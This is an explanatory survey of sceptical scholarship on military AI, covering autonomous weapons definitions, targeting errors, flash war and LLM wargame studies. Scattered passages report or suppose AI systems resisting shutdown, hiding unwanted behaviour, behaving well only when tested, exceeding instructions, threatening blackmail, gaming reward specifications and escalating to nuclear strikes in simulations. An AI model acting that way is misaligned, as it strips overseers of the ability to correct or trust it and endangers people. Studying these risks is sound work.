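# Sceptical scholarship on AI in warfare: loss of human control and the spread of AI to non-state and terrorist groups

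## What the sceptics claim and the terms of the debate

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, suggest targets, steer drones and, in some weapons, choose what to strike. Roboticists, physicists, lawyers and political scientists have argued about the dangers since the late 2000s. The sceptics among them doubt that anyone can keep military AI safe or stop it from spreading.

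One claim is that people will lose control of these weapons. Sceptics argue that a weapon that picks its own targets acts faster than people can check, in places its designers never saw, against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Sooner or later it will hit something that nobody meant it to hit. A software fault is present in every copy of the weapon, so it can repeat the error far more widely than one soldier's mistake. Where both sides field these weapons, one machine's error may trigger a response from another before a commander has read the first alert, and the harm could go far beyond one bad strike.

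The sceptics also argue that AI weapons will spread to more states and to non-state armed groups, which are organised groups that use force but belong to no state's forces, such as insurgents, cartels and terrorist organisations. A drone's AI is software, which costs almost nothing to copy, and shops sell much of the rest, whereas a tank needs a factory and a nuclear bomb needs rare material. Some AI models are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and alter them, and no government can recall the copies. The sceptics expect this spread to deepen asymmetry, a large difference between opponents in their means, their exposure to harm or their methods of fighting.

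AI can give either side an advantage in an unequal conflict. A small group may become able to reach targets that once required an air force. But in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, published by E-International Relations, the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss are more concerned with the stronger side. They argue that autonomous weapons take the soldiers of rich states out of physical danger, distance them from what they do, and leave them less able to doubt the machine's data. They add that people who cannot hit back at such an army have more reason to turn to terrorism.

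The claim about loss of human control and the claim about the spread of AI to non-state and terrorist groups are independent. A drone that its operator can control perfectly is more useful to a terrorist, and a weapon held only by a professional army can still fail. Bode and Huelss recount in E-International Relations how, in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile and shot it down.

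The remedies differ as well. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats the two fears separately. The paper defends a ban on weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. Elsewhere it warns that armed groups may acquire or modify weapons designed to attack people, and that criminals and terrorists may use them, and it gives this as one of three reasons for banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons outright. A rule requiring predictability would not cover a terrorist's well-made drone, and even the tightest export controls would not have prevented the loss of the Tornado. The two fears overlap in one respect, because a group that copies a weapon will probably test it less than an army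 would, so the spread of these weapons may also lead to more failures.

### One drone, three ways to use it

Most of the vocabulary comes down to who picks the target. Take a small four-rotor drone with an explosive charge.

In the simplest case a pilot watches the video feed and flies the drone into a truck. If the enemy jams the radio link, the attack fails.

Jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, which is a good reason to add software. The pilot now marks the truck on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the last stretch on its own, even if the link is lost. Ukraine used something close to this in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 strike on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* in Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could correct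 their flight after losing the signal. The drones could also identify and rank targets with their own cameras, which already makes it less clear whether the operator or the software selects the target.

Finally, a commander can give the drone an area and a description, such as "military trucks", and launch it. The software searches the area and attacks a shape that matches, without a person choosing that particular target. Russia's V2U drone reportedly works this way, though the account comes from Ukrainian intelligence. It is disputed whether any army has killed people with such a weapon, and a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia is one of the contested cases.

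A drone is an autonomous weapon only if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, calls selection the core of the definition. He also shows that people still do part of the selecting. They decide that rocket launchers are lawful targets, build the profile that the software will match, and set how close a match must be. The machine establishes that the object in front of it is a launcher and not, in his example, an ice-cream van, and it does this alone if nobody sees the object before the strike.

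Writers also place the human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. A human in the loop must act before each attack, as the pilot does in the first two cases. A human on the loop supervises software that will attack unless someone stops it, and a human out of the loop takes no part after launch. The same machine can move between these categories. The drone that hunts trucks has a human on the loop as long as its operator has a live picture and an abort button, but if the link is jammed, the human is out of the loop. The American definition covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of it. As quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it includes weapons that operators can override, as long as the weapons need no further input from them.

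Weapons that can choose targets without an operator, but whose owners don't use them that way, are harder to classify. Tan's example for Just Security is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can run a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Tan concludes that the drone is "reportedly run as a semi-autonomous" weapon, and that the choice to let a machine act matters as much as its ability to do so. The expert group at the Geneva talks took a different approach in the working definition it agreed in September 2026. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, its chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its purpose. The Altius would therefore seem to count as autonomous under the Geneva definition but, as its owner runs it, not under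 Washington's.

The chair also distinguished between targets chosen by people and targets chosen by the system. Officers choose the targets if they pick out a particular formation, but the system chooses them if officers name only a class of objects and it picks within that class. Tan describes a case that is hard to classify this way. A brigade sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones that then hunt down the tanks one by one are still attacking targets that a person chose.

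These definitions do not require AI. Since the 1970s, ships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and the Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it, dates from the early 1990s. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that such weapons have generally struck missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, often under supervision. The ICRC is worried that armed forces are loosening those limits on place and target just as AI enters the targeting process. In the United States, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, and a week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary to ask what would protect troops and allies if the new version cut testing or human judgement.

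Targeting software is AI decision-support software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. Unlike an autonomous weapon, it fires nothing itself. A human is in the loop by definition, so most proposed limits on autonomous weapons do not cover it. But a person counts as in the loop whether they approve a long list at a few seconds per name or study each case for an hour.

"Meaningful human control", a phrase coined by the British campaign group Article 36, is the disputed standard that a person must understand a use of force and be able to direct and stop it. The researchers Heather Roff and Richard Moyes proposed several elements, including predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, time to intervene, and someone who answers for the result. Bode and Huelss object that nobody has said how much of each is enough. The United States prefers "appropriate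 levels of human judgment", and its diplomats explained in 2016 that they had deliberately kept the phrase vague because the right level depends on the situation.

### Two senses of losing control

"Loss of control" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, a system does something its operators did not intend and cannot correct in time. For example, the truck-hunting drone, out of radio contact, wrongly matches the shape of a bus to the profile of a troop carrier. This kind of loss of control can happen even without an autonomous weapon. The Patriot crew of 2003 were in the loop, but as Bode and Huelss point out, they lacked the information they needed to doubt the system's output.

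Loss of control in the strong sense means that a system pursues its own aims and its operators cannot constrain or override it. For the drone, this would mean something like evading the abort signal because an abort would keep it from its goal. The matching software in a small drone does not do this. The fear is about general-purpose AI models that plan and act over many steps, and militaries are moving towards using such models in their staffs. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and carry out actions alongside human officers.

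Much of the dispute comes from confusing the two senses of losing control. When a sceptic warns that armies will lose control of their weapons, meaning that a weapon may mistake a bus for a troop carrier, a critic may take this as a prediction of robot revolt and reply that drones have no will. The reply is true but doesn't address the warning. The reverse also happens, when a writer treats a case of mistaken identity, such as the Tornado, as a sign that machines are breaking free of human control. Everyday phrases add to the confusion. *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* (2026), an article by Iain Overton of the charity Action on Armed Violence, has a title that fits either sense.

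The distinction matters because the safeguards differ. Testing, a small search area, a short flight time and a working abort button all reduce weak loss of control. If a system works to keep itself running, an abort button helps only if the system obeys it. Some cases fall in between, such as an AI agent that gets round a restriction to finish the job it was given. It has not misread anything, but it may have no aim beyond the one its user set.

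### From a committee to a film

Organised opposition began in 2009, when the British roboticist Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. The Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and in the same year a Human Rights Watch report distinguished between weapons with a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with Sharkey's committee on its steering group. States began discussing the subject in Geneva a year later. In July 2015 more than a thousand AI researchers signed an open letter that warned of an arms race and called for a ban.

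In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, released the eight-minute film *Slaughterbots* with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In the film, an executive on a stage shows off palm-sized drones that recognise a face and fire a small charge into the skull, and boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown people get hold of the drones and murder members of Congress and student activists. The film had more than two million views on YouTube, and the campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva the same month.

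The film combined the two fears in a single story about machines that kill without a human decision and that anybody can obtain. But the drones in the film work as designed, and the loss of control occurs when a government can no longer control who owns them. After the film, it became easy to confuse this with operators being unable to stop their own machine.

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, answered in December 2017 that armies already had ways to jam or shoot down small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He said a treaty would not keep terrorists from building crude versions, and that the weapons on screen were "fairly discriminate". Russell and three co-authors replied the following month. Their main argument was that such weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because whoever has them can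 launch as many as they like. A Swiss government centre later fired a three-gram charge at a model head and judged survival very unlikely. The test is decent evidence about the charge, but it doesn't show whether thousands of drones could find their victims.

### Who holds which position

The sceptics have different fears. Sharkey argues that machines cannot judge who is a civilian, because the law does not define the term in a way that a programmer could encode and machines do not understand situations well enough to work it out. Altmann worries more about escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to nuclear use, when two automated forces react to each other faster than people can follow. Russell's argument about weapons concerns scale. It is separate from his extensive writing about AI in general escaping human control, though readers tend to assume that his drones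 are an example of that. He said that he wanted the film to displace the *Terminator* picture of killer robots. Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies the history of terrorism, focuses almost entirely on the second claim. She argues that cheap, open technology arms individuals and small groups, much as dynamite did in the nineteenth century.

Among the critics of the sceptics, the political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that AI will transform war in the way both its promoters and its opponents expect. He argues that a machine's predictions are useful only with good data and people who can judge what to do about them, so an army that adopts AI may come to depend more on human judgement. Antonio Calcara and his colleagues argue that drones have not overturned air warfare, because defenders adapt and using drones well takes skills and supporting systems that weaker forces lack. A sceptic who fears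 the loss of human control could accept nearly all of this, since a weapon can kill the wrong people without transforming war. The argument about drones is a stronger objection to the claim that AI weapons will spread to non-state and terrorist groups, because that claim assumes the weapons are useful to those who have little else.

Michael Horowitz is harder to place. As a Pentagon official, he presented the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 and told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). As a political scientist, he runs experiments on some of the sceptics' fears, including automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice against one's own judgement or the evidence. Its opposite is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice from a machine that one would accept from a person. The comparable question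 for Cronin's side of the debate is uplift, the ability a person gains from AI beyond what other available tools would give.

Each kind of evidence in this debate can support a different kind of claim. A theoretical argument can show that a failure is possible. A simulated crisis can show how a language model behaves in a game, and an experiment can show how people treat a machine's advice under test conditions. A battlefield report can establish that a weapon was used, and an incident record can establish that an AI agent has overstepped at least once. A record of armed groups can show what they have already done, while a trial of AI assistance can measure how much it helped the participants on the tasks tested. An opinion survey can show what people believe, and a treaty record can show what governments are willing to sign.

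## Theoretical arguments that humans could lose control

Much of the sceptics' case is theoretical, because they began making it before there were many incidents to cite. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which takes a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on the decision. On this definition, a commander can lose control without any machine gaining it. Software that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier breaks the loop at the sensing stage, and an exchange of fire that ends before anyone has read the alert breaks it at the acting stage.

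Sceptics argue that humans could lose control in four ways. Recognition software fails in unfamiliar conditions, opposing machines react to each other faster than people can intervene, rivalry leads armies to remove human checks, or a capable system pursues an aim its operators did not intend. Only the last of these is loss of control in the strong sense.

### Recognition software in unfamiliar conditions

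Recognition software learns from labelled examples, and it will use any feature that distinguishes the labels, relevant or not. Sceptics expect it to mislabel things in war because war produces scenes that the examples did not include.

There is good evidence that image-recognition networks can become much less accurate in new surroundings. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images, a task on which random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The network identified 96.8% of vehicles correctly at the two sites where it was trained, but only 22.8% at a factory, in a town and in woodland.

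To find out why, Shaya blanked out the vehicles and left only the ground around them. A network trained on these images still identified the vehicle correctly 75.6% of the time at the familiar sites, but only 6.9% of the time at the new ones. So the ground alone was usually enough to identify the vehicle at a familiar site. Removing the background instead of the vehicle raised accuracy at the new sites to 30.8%, which leaves most of the fall in accuracy unexplained. In the same test on an older collection of images of ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank, a network identified the blanked-out vehicle 73.3% of the time.

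Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. It averaged 57% when the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees away from any in training, and 26% at 45 degrees. In another test, Shaya gave the network images from the new angle for all but a few vehicle types. The network did worse on the missing types than when it had no images from that angle, and mostly labelled them as types it had been given. An army that has photographed enemy launchers from every side, but local farm lorries from only a few, could have the same problem.

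Even good civilian software performs poorly on military images. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, from European defence laboratories and arms companies, tested eight families of object detector on footage from a French military site and a Norwegian test range. The software only had to find people and vehicles, without telling a tank from a van. The best detector scored close to 30% on average precision, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved results on aerial footage but worsened them on footage taken from the ground. They concluded that training on military images is "still crucial".

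That conclusion is also the natural reply to the sceptics, because both experiments used software that nobody had prepared for the place where it would work, and a careful army would prepare it. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and Bastian, 2025), which has a co-author at the US Military Academy, introduces sets of simulated aerial images in different weather so that developers can look for such failures before deployment. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) discusses monitoring a drone's software during use to detect when conditions no longer match its training.

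Monitoring a system's accuracy in battle is also difficult, because there are no correct answers to check its outputs against. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that a common way of estimating a radar detector's accuracy from its own outputs tends to overestimate it when conditions change. The paper offers a better estimator, so this problem may be solvable. The technical premise is therefore strong, and the argument is most open to challenge in its assumption that armies will send weapons into conditions they have not tested. Armies can avoid doing so in a planned strike on an air base, but this is much harder in a long war against an enemy who keeps changing his camouflage.

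### A thousand objects, ten targets

Software that is accurate by ordinary standards can still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 objects, of which 10 are lawful targets. Its software finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. On average, it flags 9.5 real targets (95% of 10) and 19.8 false ones (2% of 990), so about two flags in three are wrong.

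*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula. If π is the share of objects that are targets, s the share of targets that the software finds and q the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)). The same software gives very different results as targets become more common:

| Lawful targets among 1,000 objects | Real targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
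|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 20.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

People who hear "95% accurate" tend to forget how rare targets are, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, found that specialists in computer intrusion still make this error, and writes that there is still no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. With 10 targets in 1,000 objects, the software would have to flag only about one innocent object in 2,000 for 95% of its flags to be right. Unfamiliar conditions tend to raise the false-flag rate. If it rises from 2% to 10%, the software flags 99 innocent objects and only 9% of its flags are right.

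A hundred searches of similar areas would flag about 950 targets and 1,980 other objects. If each search used one drone, carrying one charge, that attacked a flagged object at random, about 68 of the hundred drones would hit something that is not a target. Even if half the objects were targets, a hundred launches would produce about two wrong strikes on average, with an 88% chance of at least one if the errors are independent.

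The outcomes of different launches are probably not independent, because every copy of the software has the same flaws. A fleet might go for months without a wrong strike in one valley and then make dozens in the next, where the farm buildings have a different kind of roof. A record of successful launches is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the outcomes were independent.

But nobody has to launch a weapon into an area where only one object in a hundred is a target. A commander who sends the drone only against an armoured column in open desert is at the bottom of the table before the software analyses anything. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report from the American military research organisation CNA, argues more generally that armed forces use weapons as one part of a larger process, and that the real risk from the commonly voiced fears is low once that process is taken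 into account. Human review is another part of the process. A reviewer who rejected nine in ten of the false flags, and none of the real ones, would leave 9.5 targets and 2 mistakes. The calculation therefore shows how much depends on where an army uses autonomous weapons and on whether the reviewer really does catch nine in ten false flags, but it doesn't prove that these weapons hit mostly innocent objects.

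### Flash crash and flash war

On 6 May 2010, American share indices plunged and recovered in less than half an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts that almost $1 trillion in market value disappeared, and that investigators traced the fall to a single large order and the automated selling that followed. Nobody had programmed a crash, but trading programs sold because prices were falling, and their sales pushed prices down further.

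*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term "flash war" for a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks too fast for anyone to stop. Such a war could start, for instance, if two navies were in the same strait, each with armed drones allowed to return fire without human approval. If one drone misread a manoeuvre and fired, the other side's drones would fire back as designed, and the first side's drones would do the same. Ten more shots could follow before an officer learned of the first.

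Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. Paul Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) notes that war has no overarching authority that could enforce a failsafe.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to expect such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are, because their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. He called these accidents normal because they arise from the structure of the system and don't require a major mistake. Scharre applied the theory to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous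 Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security that has a separate chapter on competition between adversaries. Competition makes Perrow's problem worse because two opposing automated forces form a single system that nobody designed as a whole, and neither army can rehearse with the other's software.

Scholars of "high-reliability organisations" dispute Perrow's pessimism. They point to aircraft carriers and air-traffic control, where training, redundancy and a habit of reporting small errors help people run complex and dangerous operations for years with few accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames military accidents partly on how armed forces buy and develop software, practices they could change. But carrier crews become reliable by practising the same operation every day, which is impossible for a war between automated forces.

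The comparison with the stock market is weaker than the theory behind it. A spiral grows only if each reply is larger than the attack that prompted it. If both sides answer with 1.2 times the force they receive, the tenth reply is about six times as large as the opening attack; at 0.8 times, it is about a tenth as large, and the fight dies out. A trading program can sell again in milliseconds, but missiles take time to fly and patrols run out of ammunition. The argument does show how two patrols could destroy each other by mistake, but this would lead to war only if political leaders chose to escalate or had already handed that choice to machines.

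In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) think such a handover is possible. They describe how automated self-defence could amount to starting a war, through clashes between uncrewed submarines or aircraft, or through automatic replies to a cyber attack. The flash-war argument is strongest for computer networks, because no aircraft or missile has to travel to a target. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre says cyber operations already move at machine speed and calls for circuit breakers in military AI.

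Human intervention does not always calm a crisis. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that human investors made the 2010 crash worse by selling in fright. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that autonomous systems could shorten the time for decisions, but allows that they could also help countries buy time. For example, a government may feel less pressure to retaliate after losing a drone than after losing a crew.

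### What Petrov's decision can prove

The sceptics' favourite example of a person who took time to think is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the satellite warning system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that the false alarm could have triggered a nuclear war if an AI had been in control.

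The 1983 false alarm shows that warning systems can report an attack that isn't there, and that people can catch the error. But one case can't show how often people catch such errors, and the sample is biased, because if someone in Petrov's place had failed, there might be nobody left to describe it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also received a false report from a machine, and they did not overrule it.

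It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. He had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report. Figures in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) suggest that checking doubtful warnings was routine, at least on the American side. Between 1977 and 1985, the North American air-defence command held more than 20,000 first-stage conferences on possible missile attacks, and 1,152 of them went on to a second stage. None led to a launch. This record is better evidence that layers of human checking work than Petrov's story is, though the people in those conferences usually had more than one sensor to consult.

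A machine in Petrov's place would have launched if its orders were to fire on a satellite warning, but not if they were to wait for confirmation from ground radar. A programmer could also have written Petrov's reasoning into the software as a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike. The sceptics' best answer is that nobody had written that rule. Petrov used reasoning that was not in his instructions, and the next false alarm may require different reasoning.

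People also make these decisions badly. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, observes that throughout history those who fight wars have overestimated their chances and underestimated what they would lose, and that people have gone to war out of revenge and fear when calculation would have ruled it out. Renic still opposes leaving such judgements to AI. He argues that data cannot settle what would count as success, and that a precise-looking probability would discourage leaders from asking that question.

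### Rivalry and the human check

Sceptics argue that rivalry will stop armies from keeping human checks on their weapons, however valuable those checks are. A weapon that waits for approval is slower than one that does not, and in some fights the slower side loses. Neither side can be sure that the other has kept its checks. Each side therefore does better by removing its own checks, whatever the other does, but both end up less safe than if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, has asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

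The human check on weapons can also disappear without anyone abolishing it. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) write that "human-in-the-loop" used to imply hands-on remote control but is coming to mean a person who presses a "go" button with little insight into what the weapon is doing or why. They expect the pressure to automate to grow, and report that China and Russia aim to begin large-scale automation of their forces between 2028 and 2030. Technology companies have also dropped some of their own restrictions. Erskine and Miller report that OpenAI lifted its general ban on military uses in January 2024 but kept its ban on weapons development, and that Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

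Scharre doubts that "arms race" is the right term for military competition over AI. He told Rodriguez that AI takes only about 1% of the American defence budget, and that the real competition is over which armed forces can learn to use it. Even in that competition, an army anxious to adopt AI first may skip a check.

The more serious objection is that removing the human may be no advantage. Commanders want a weapon that behaves the same way every time, since an unpredictable one may hit friendly troops or waste ammunition, and they have to answer for the result. In the example with 10 targets among 1,000 objects, unreviewed software wastes two strikes in three. If a reviewer catches nine in ten of the mistakes, more than four strikes in five are aimed at real targets. An army short of munitions would therefore keep that reviewer out of self-interest alone and would face no dilemma.

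This reply works best when there are minutes to spare. A ship under missile attack has only seconds, and nobody can review the decisions of a drone whose radio link is jammed. Commanders also care about some errors more than others. A weapon that never hits its own side but sometimes kills civilians may seem reliable enough to the army that uses it.

Jon Lindsay raises a more basic objection. He doubts that armies can automate as much as the argument assumes. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) he divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes data and judgement more valuable. In his example, a weather model can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. Commercial AI works because businesses operate among stable institutions, with common data standards,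 enforceable contracts and broad agreement about what counts as success. War disrupts all of these. Lindsay goes through eight conditions that economists associate with successful automation, such as plentiful examples, clear feedback and a task that changes slowly, and finds that war makes nearly all of them hard to meet. The need for a slowly changing task counts directly against the flash-war argument, because if AI speeds up war, it undermines a condition that AI needs to work.

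Lindsay uses the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically, as his historical example. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its advisory panel in the 1980s because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. Programmers would have to guess what Soviet weapons and decoys looked like, the Soviets could change them on the day of battle, and no realistic test was possible. Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field. In Vietnam, for example, programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Lindsay concludes that AI will do best in orderly work such as logistics and personnel.

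If Lindsay is right, fully automated armies are unlikely, and so are the larger versions of flash war. But his argument concerns what automation can do well, and armies may field weapons that work badly. He acknowledges that services and contractors have reasons to oversell AI and undervalue the human work behind it. Parnas's objections implied that even a working missile shield would be dangerous to trust, but they would not have stopped a government from switching one on. Lindsay also expects enemies to deliberately move the fighting into situations for which an AI system has no training, which is what the sceptics fear about recognition software. His institutional argument mainly weakens the idea that rivalry must end with people out of the loop, and it hardly affects the claim that automated weapons will make mistakes.

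### Aims that the operators did not intend

One argument is that AI models could learn aims their developers didn't intend. Developers reward certain outputs during training rather than writing a model's aims line by line, and the model learns whatever earns the reward. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe a result called specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions to the letter but violates their intention. Suppose an army rewards a planning system for reducing the number of enemy rocket launches that the army's sensors report. The system could earn the reward by destroying the launchers or by switching off the sensors.

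Operators could notice and correct a fault like this. But the sceptics add that a system with almost any long-term aim can pursue it better if nobody shuts it down, so a capable enough system may learn to avoid shutdown and to hide behaviour that would prompt it. If the system also has authority over weapons or communications, its operators may be unable to take that authority back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists concealing undesirable actions and resisting shutdown among the possible effects of misalignment, a conflict between a system's behaviour and people's intentions. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) applies the concern to military AI agents, which interpret goals in ordinary language, plan over many steps, operate other software and work with other agents. The paper argues that each of these abilities introduces a kind of control failure that older military automation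 did not have.

An army would want to check a system's aims before trusting it, but there is no accepted way to do so. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares the problem with verifying a nuclear treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument gives a comparable reading of an AI model, and research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. Tests are also weaker evidence for a model than for a missile, since a model might behave well only because it is being tested.

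Models have escalated conflicts in wargames, and AI agents have exceeded their instructions in real use, so there is already evidence that AI systems do things nobody intended. It is more doubtful that a system would work against its operators persistently and have the means to succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, and says it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. It also cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback they receive, which suggests that the problem will not go away as models improve.

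Erskine and Miller reject this account entirely. They argue that language models produce probable text and only imitate deliberation, and that the danger is leaders mistaking the imitation for judgement and leaving decisions to it. Their warning about leaders is persuasive, but it doesn't answer the sceptics, whose argument depends only on how AI systems behave. A heat-seeking missile follows an aircraft without understanding what an aircraft is. A better safeguard is for armies to limit what a system is allowed to do. A planning model that can't send orders can't carry out a plan of its own, though it can still give terrible advice.

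### Whether smaller wars raise the risk

Most writers on advanced AI and war focus on the United States and China, but Kempkey and colleagues examine civil wars, proxy wars and conflicts that involve armed groups. They ask whether these wars make loss of control in the strong sense more likely or more harmful. They call this the "most speculative" of their three hypotheses; the other two concern the effects of small wars on great-power conflict and on terrorism. They don't quantify it because the evidence would not support even rough estimates. They describe three pathways by which small wars could have this effect.

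War creates pressure to deploy AI early. A government that is losing ground may decide that a month's delay is more dangerous than a flaw in the software, and put a system into its command network before anyone has finished checking it. This argument assumes that making AI safe takes extra time or reduces performance, which may not be true of future systems. Kempkey and colleagues also note, against their own argument, that leaders at war may become more cautious about unpredictable technology when a failure could be disastrous.

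A long war can also lead a government to give AI wider powers. Officials die, flee or join the army, and software takes over intelligence, coordination and some decisions. A misaligned system in that position would have sensitive data, the ability to issue commands and fewer people checking its actions. If officials keep the power to approve and override its decisions, AI could instead increase their control. It might also strengthen a weak administration by improving its records and reducing corruption.

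Finally, war makes a failure harder to detect and stop. Outsiders may not learn that a system in a war zone is misbehaving, or may be unable to tell its actions from those of the people fighting there. When many AI systems interact, the failure may not come from any single one. Even when someone identifies the faulty system, nobody may have both the legal authority and the physical access to shut it down. Satellite images and other public sources could make war zones easier to observe, so Kempkey and colleagues suspect that stopping a failure will be the larger problem.

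These pathways describe how war could make a misaligned system more dangerous, but haste is the only cause of misalignment they include. They also depend on governments and armed groups outside the great powers obtaining AI capable enough to escape control, through open-weight models or some other route. Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when that might happen, and they are unsure whether small wars would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition over AI already creates.

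## Simulated crises run with language models

Researchers simulate nuclear crises to study how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would handle them. The researchers give a model a role, such as the leader of a country, describe a situation, and supply a list of actions that ranges from sending a message to launching nuclear weapons. The model chooses an action, a program works out the consequences, and the next turn begins.

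Researchers score the models' choices so that they can compare runs. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, sorted 27 actions into six categories. De-escalation scores −2, keeping the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A country that takes one de-escalating action, one act of posturing and one non-violent escalation in a turn scores 14. The weights, under which one nuclear strike outweighs 29 acts of de-escalation, are a judgement about how bad each step is, and they also tried two other scales.

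### Two early studies

In each simulation, copies of a single model ran eight fictional countries, which dealt with one another for 14 turns with no human involved. The models were told that their actions would have real consequences, and their instructions did not mention a simulation. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no incident.

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant decline over the 14 turns. GPT-3.5's average score in the runs without an opening incident rose from about 10 to 26. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers could not predict the pattern. The countries also kept building up their forces. Nuclear strikes were rare. In the runs without an opening incident, they made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. A version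 of GPT-4 without safety training chose them 7% of the time and once gave the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

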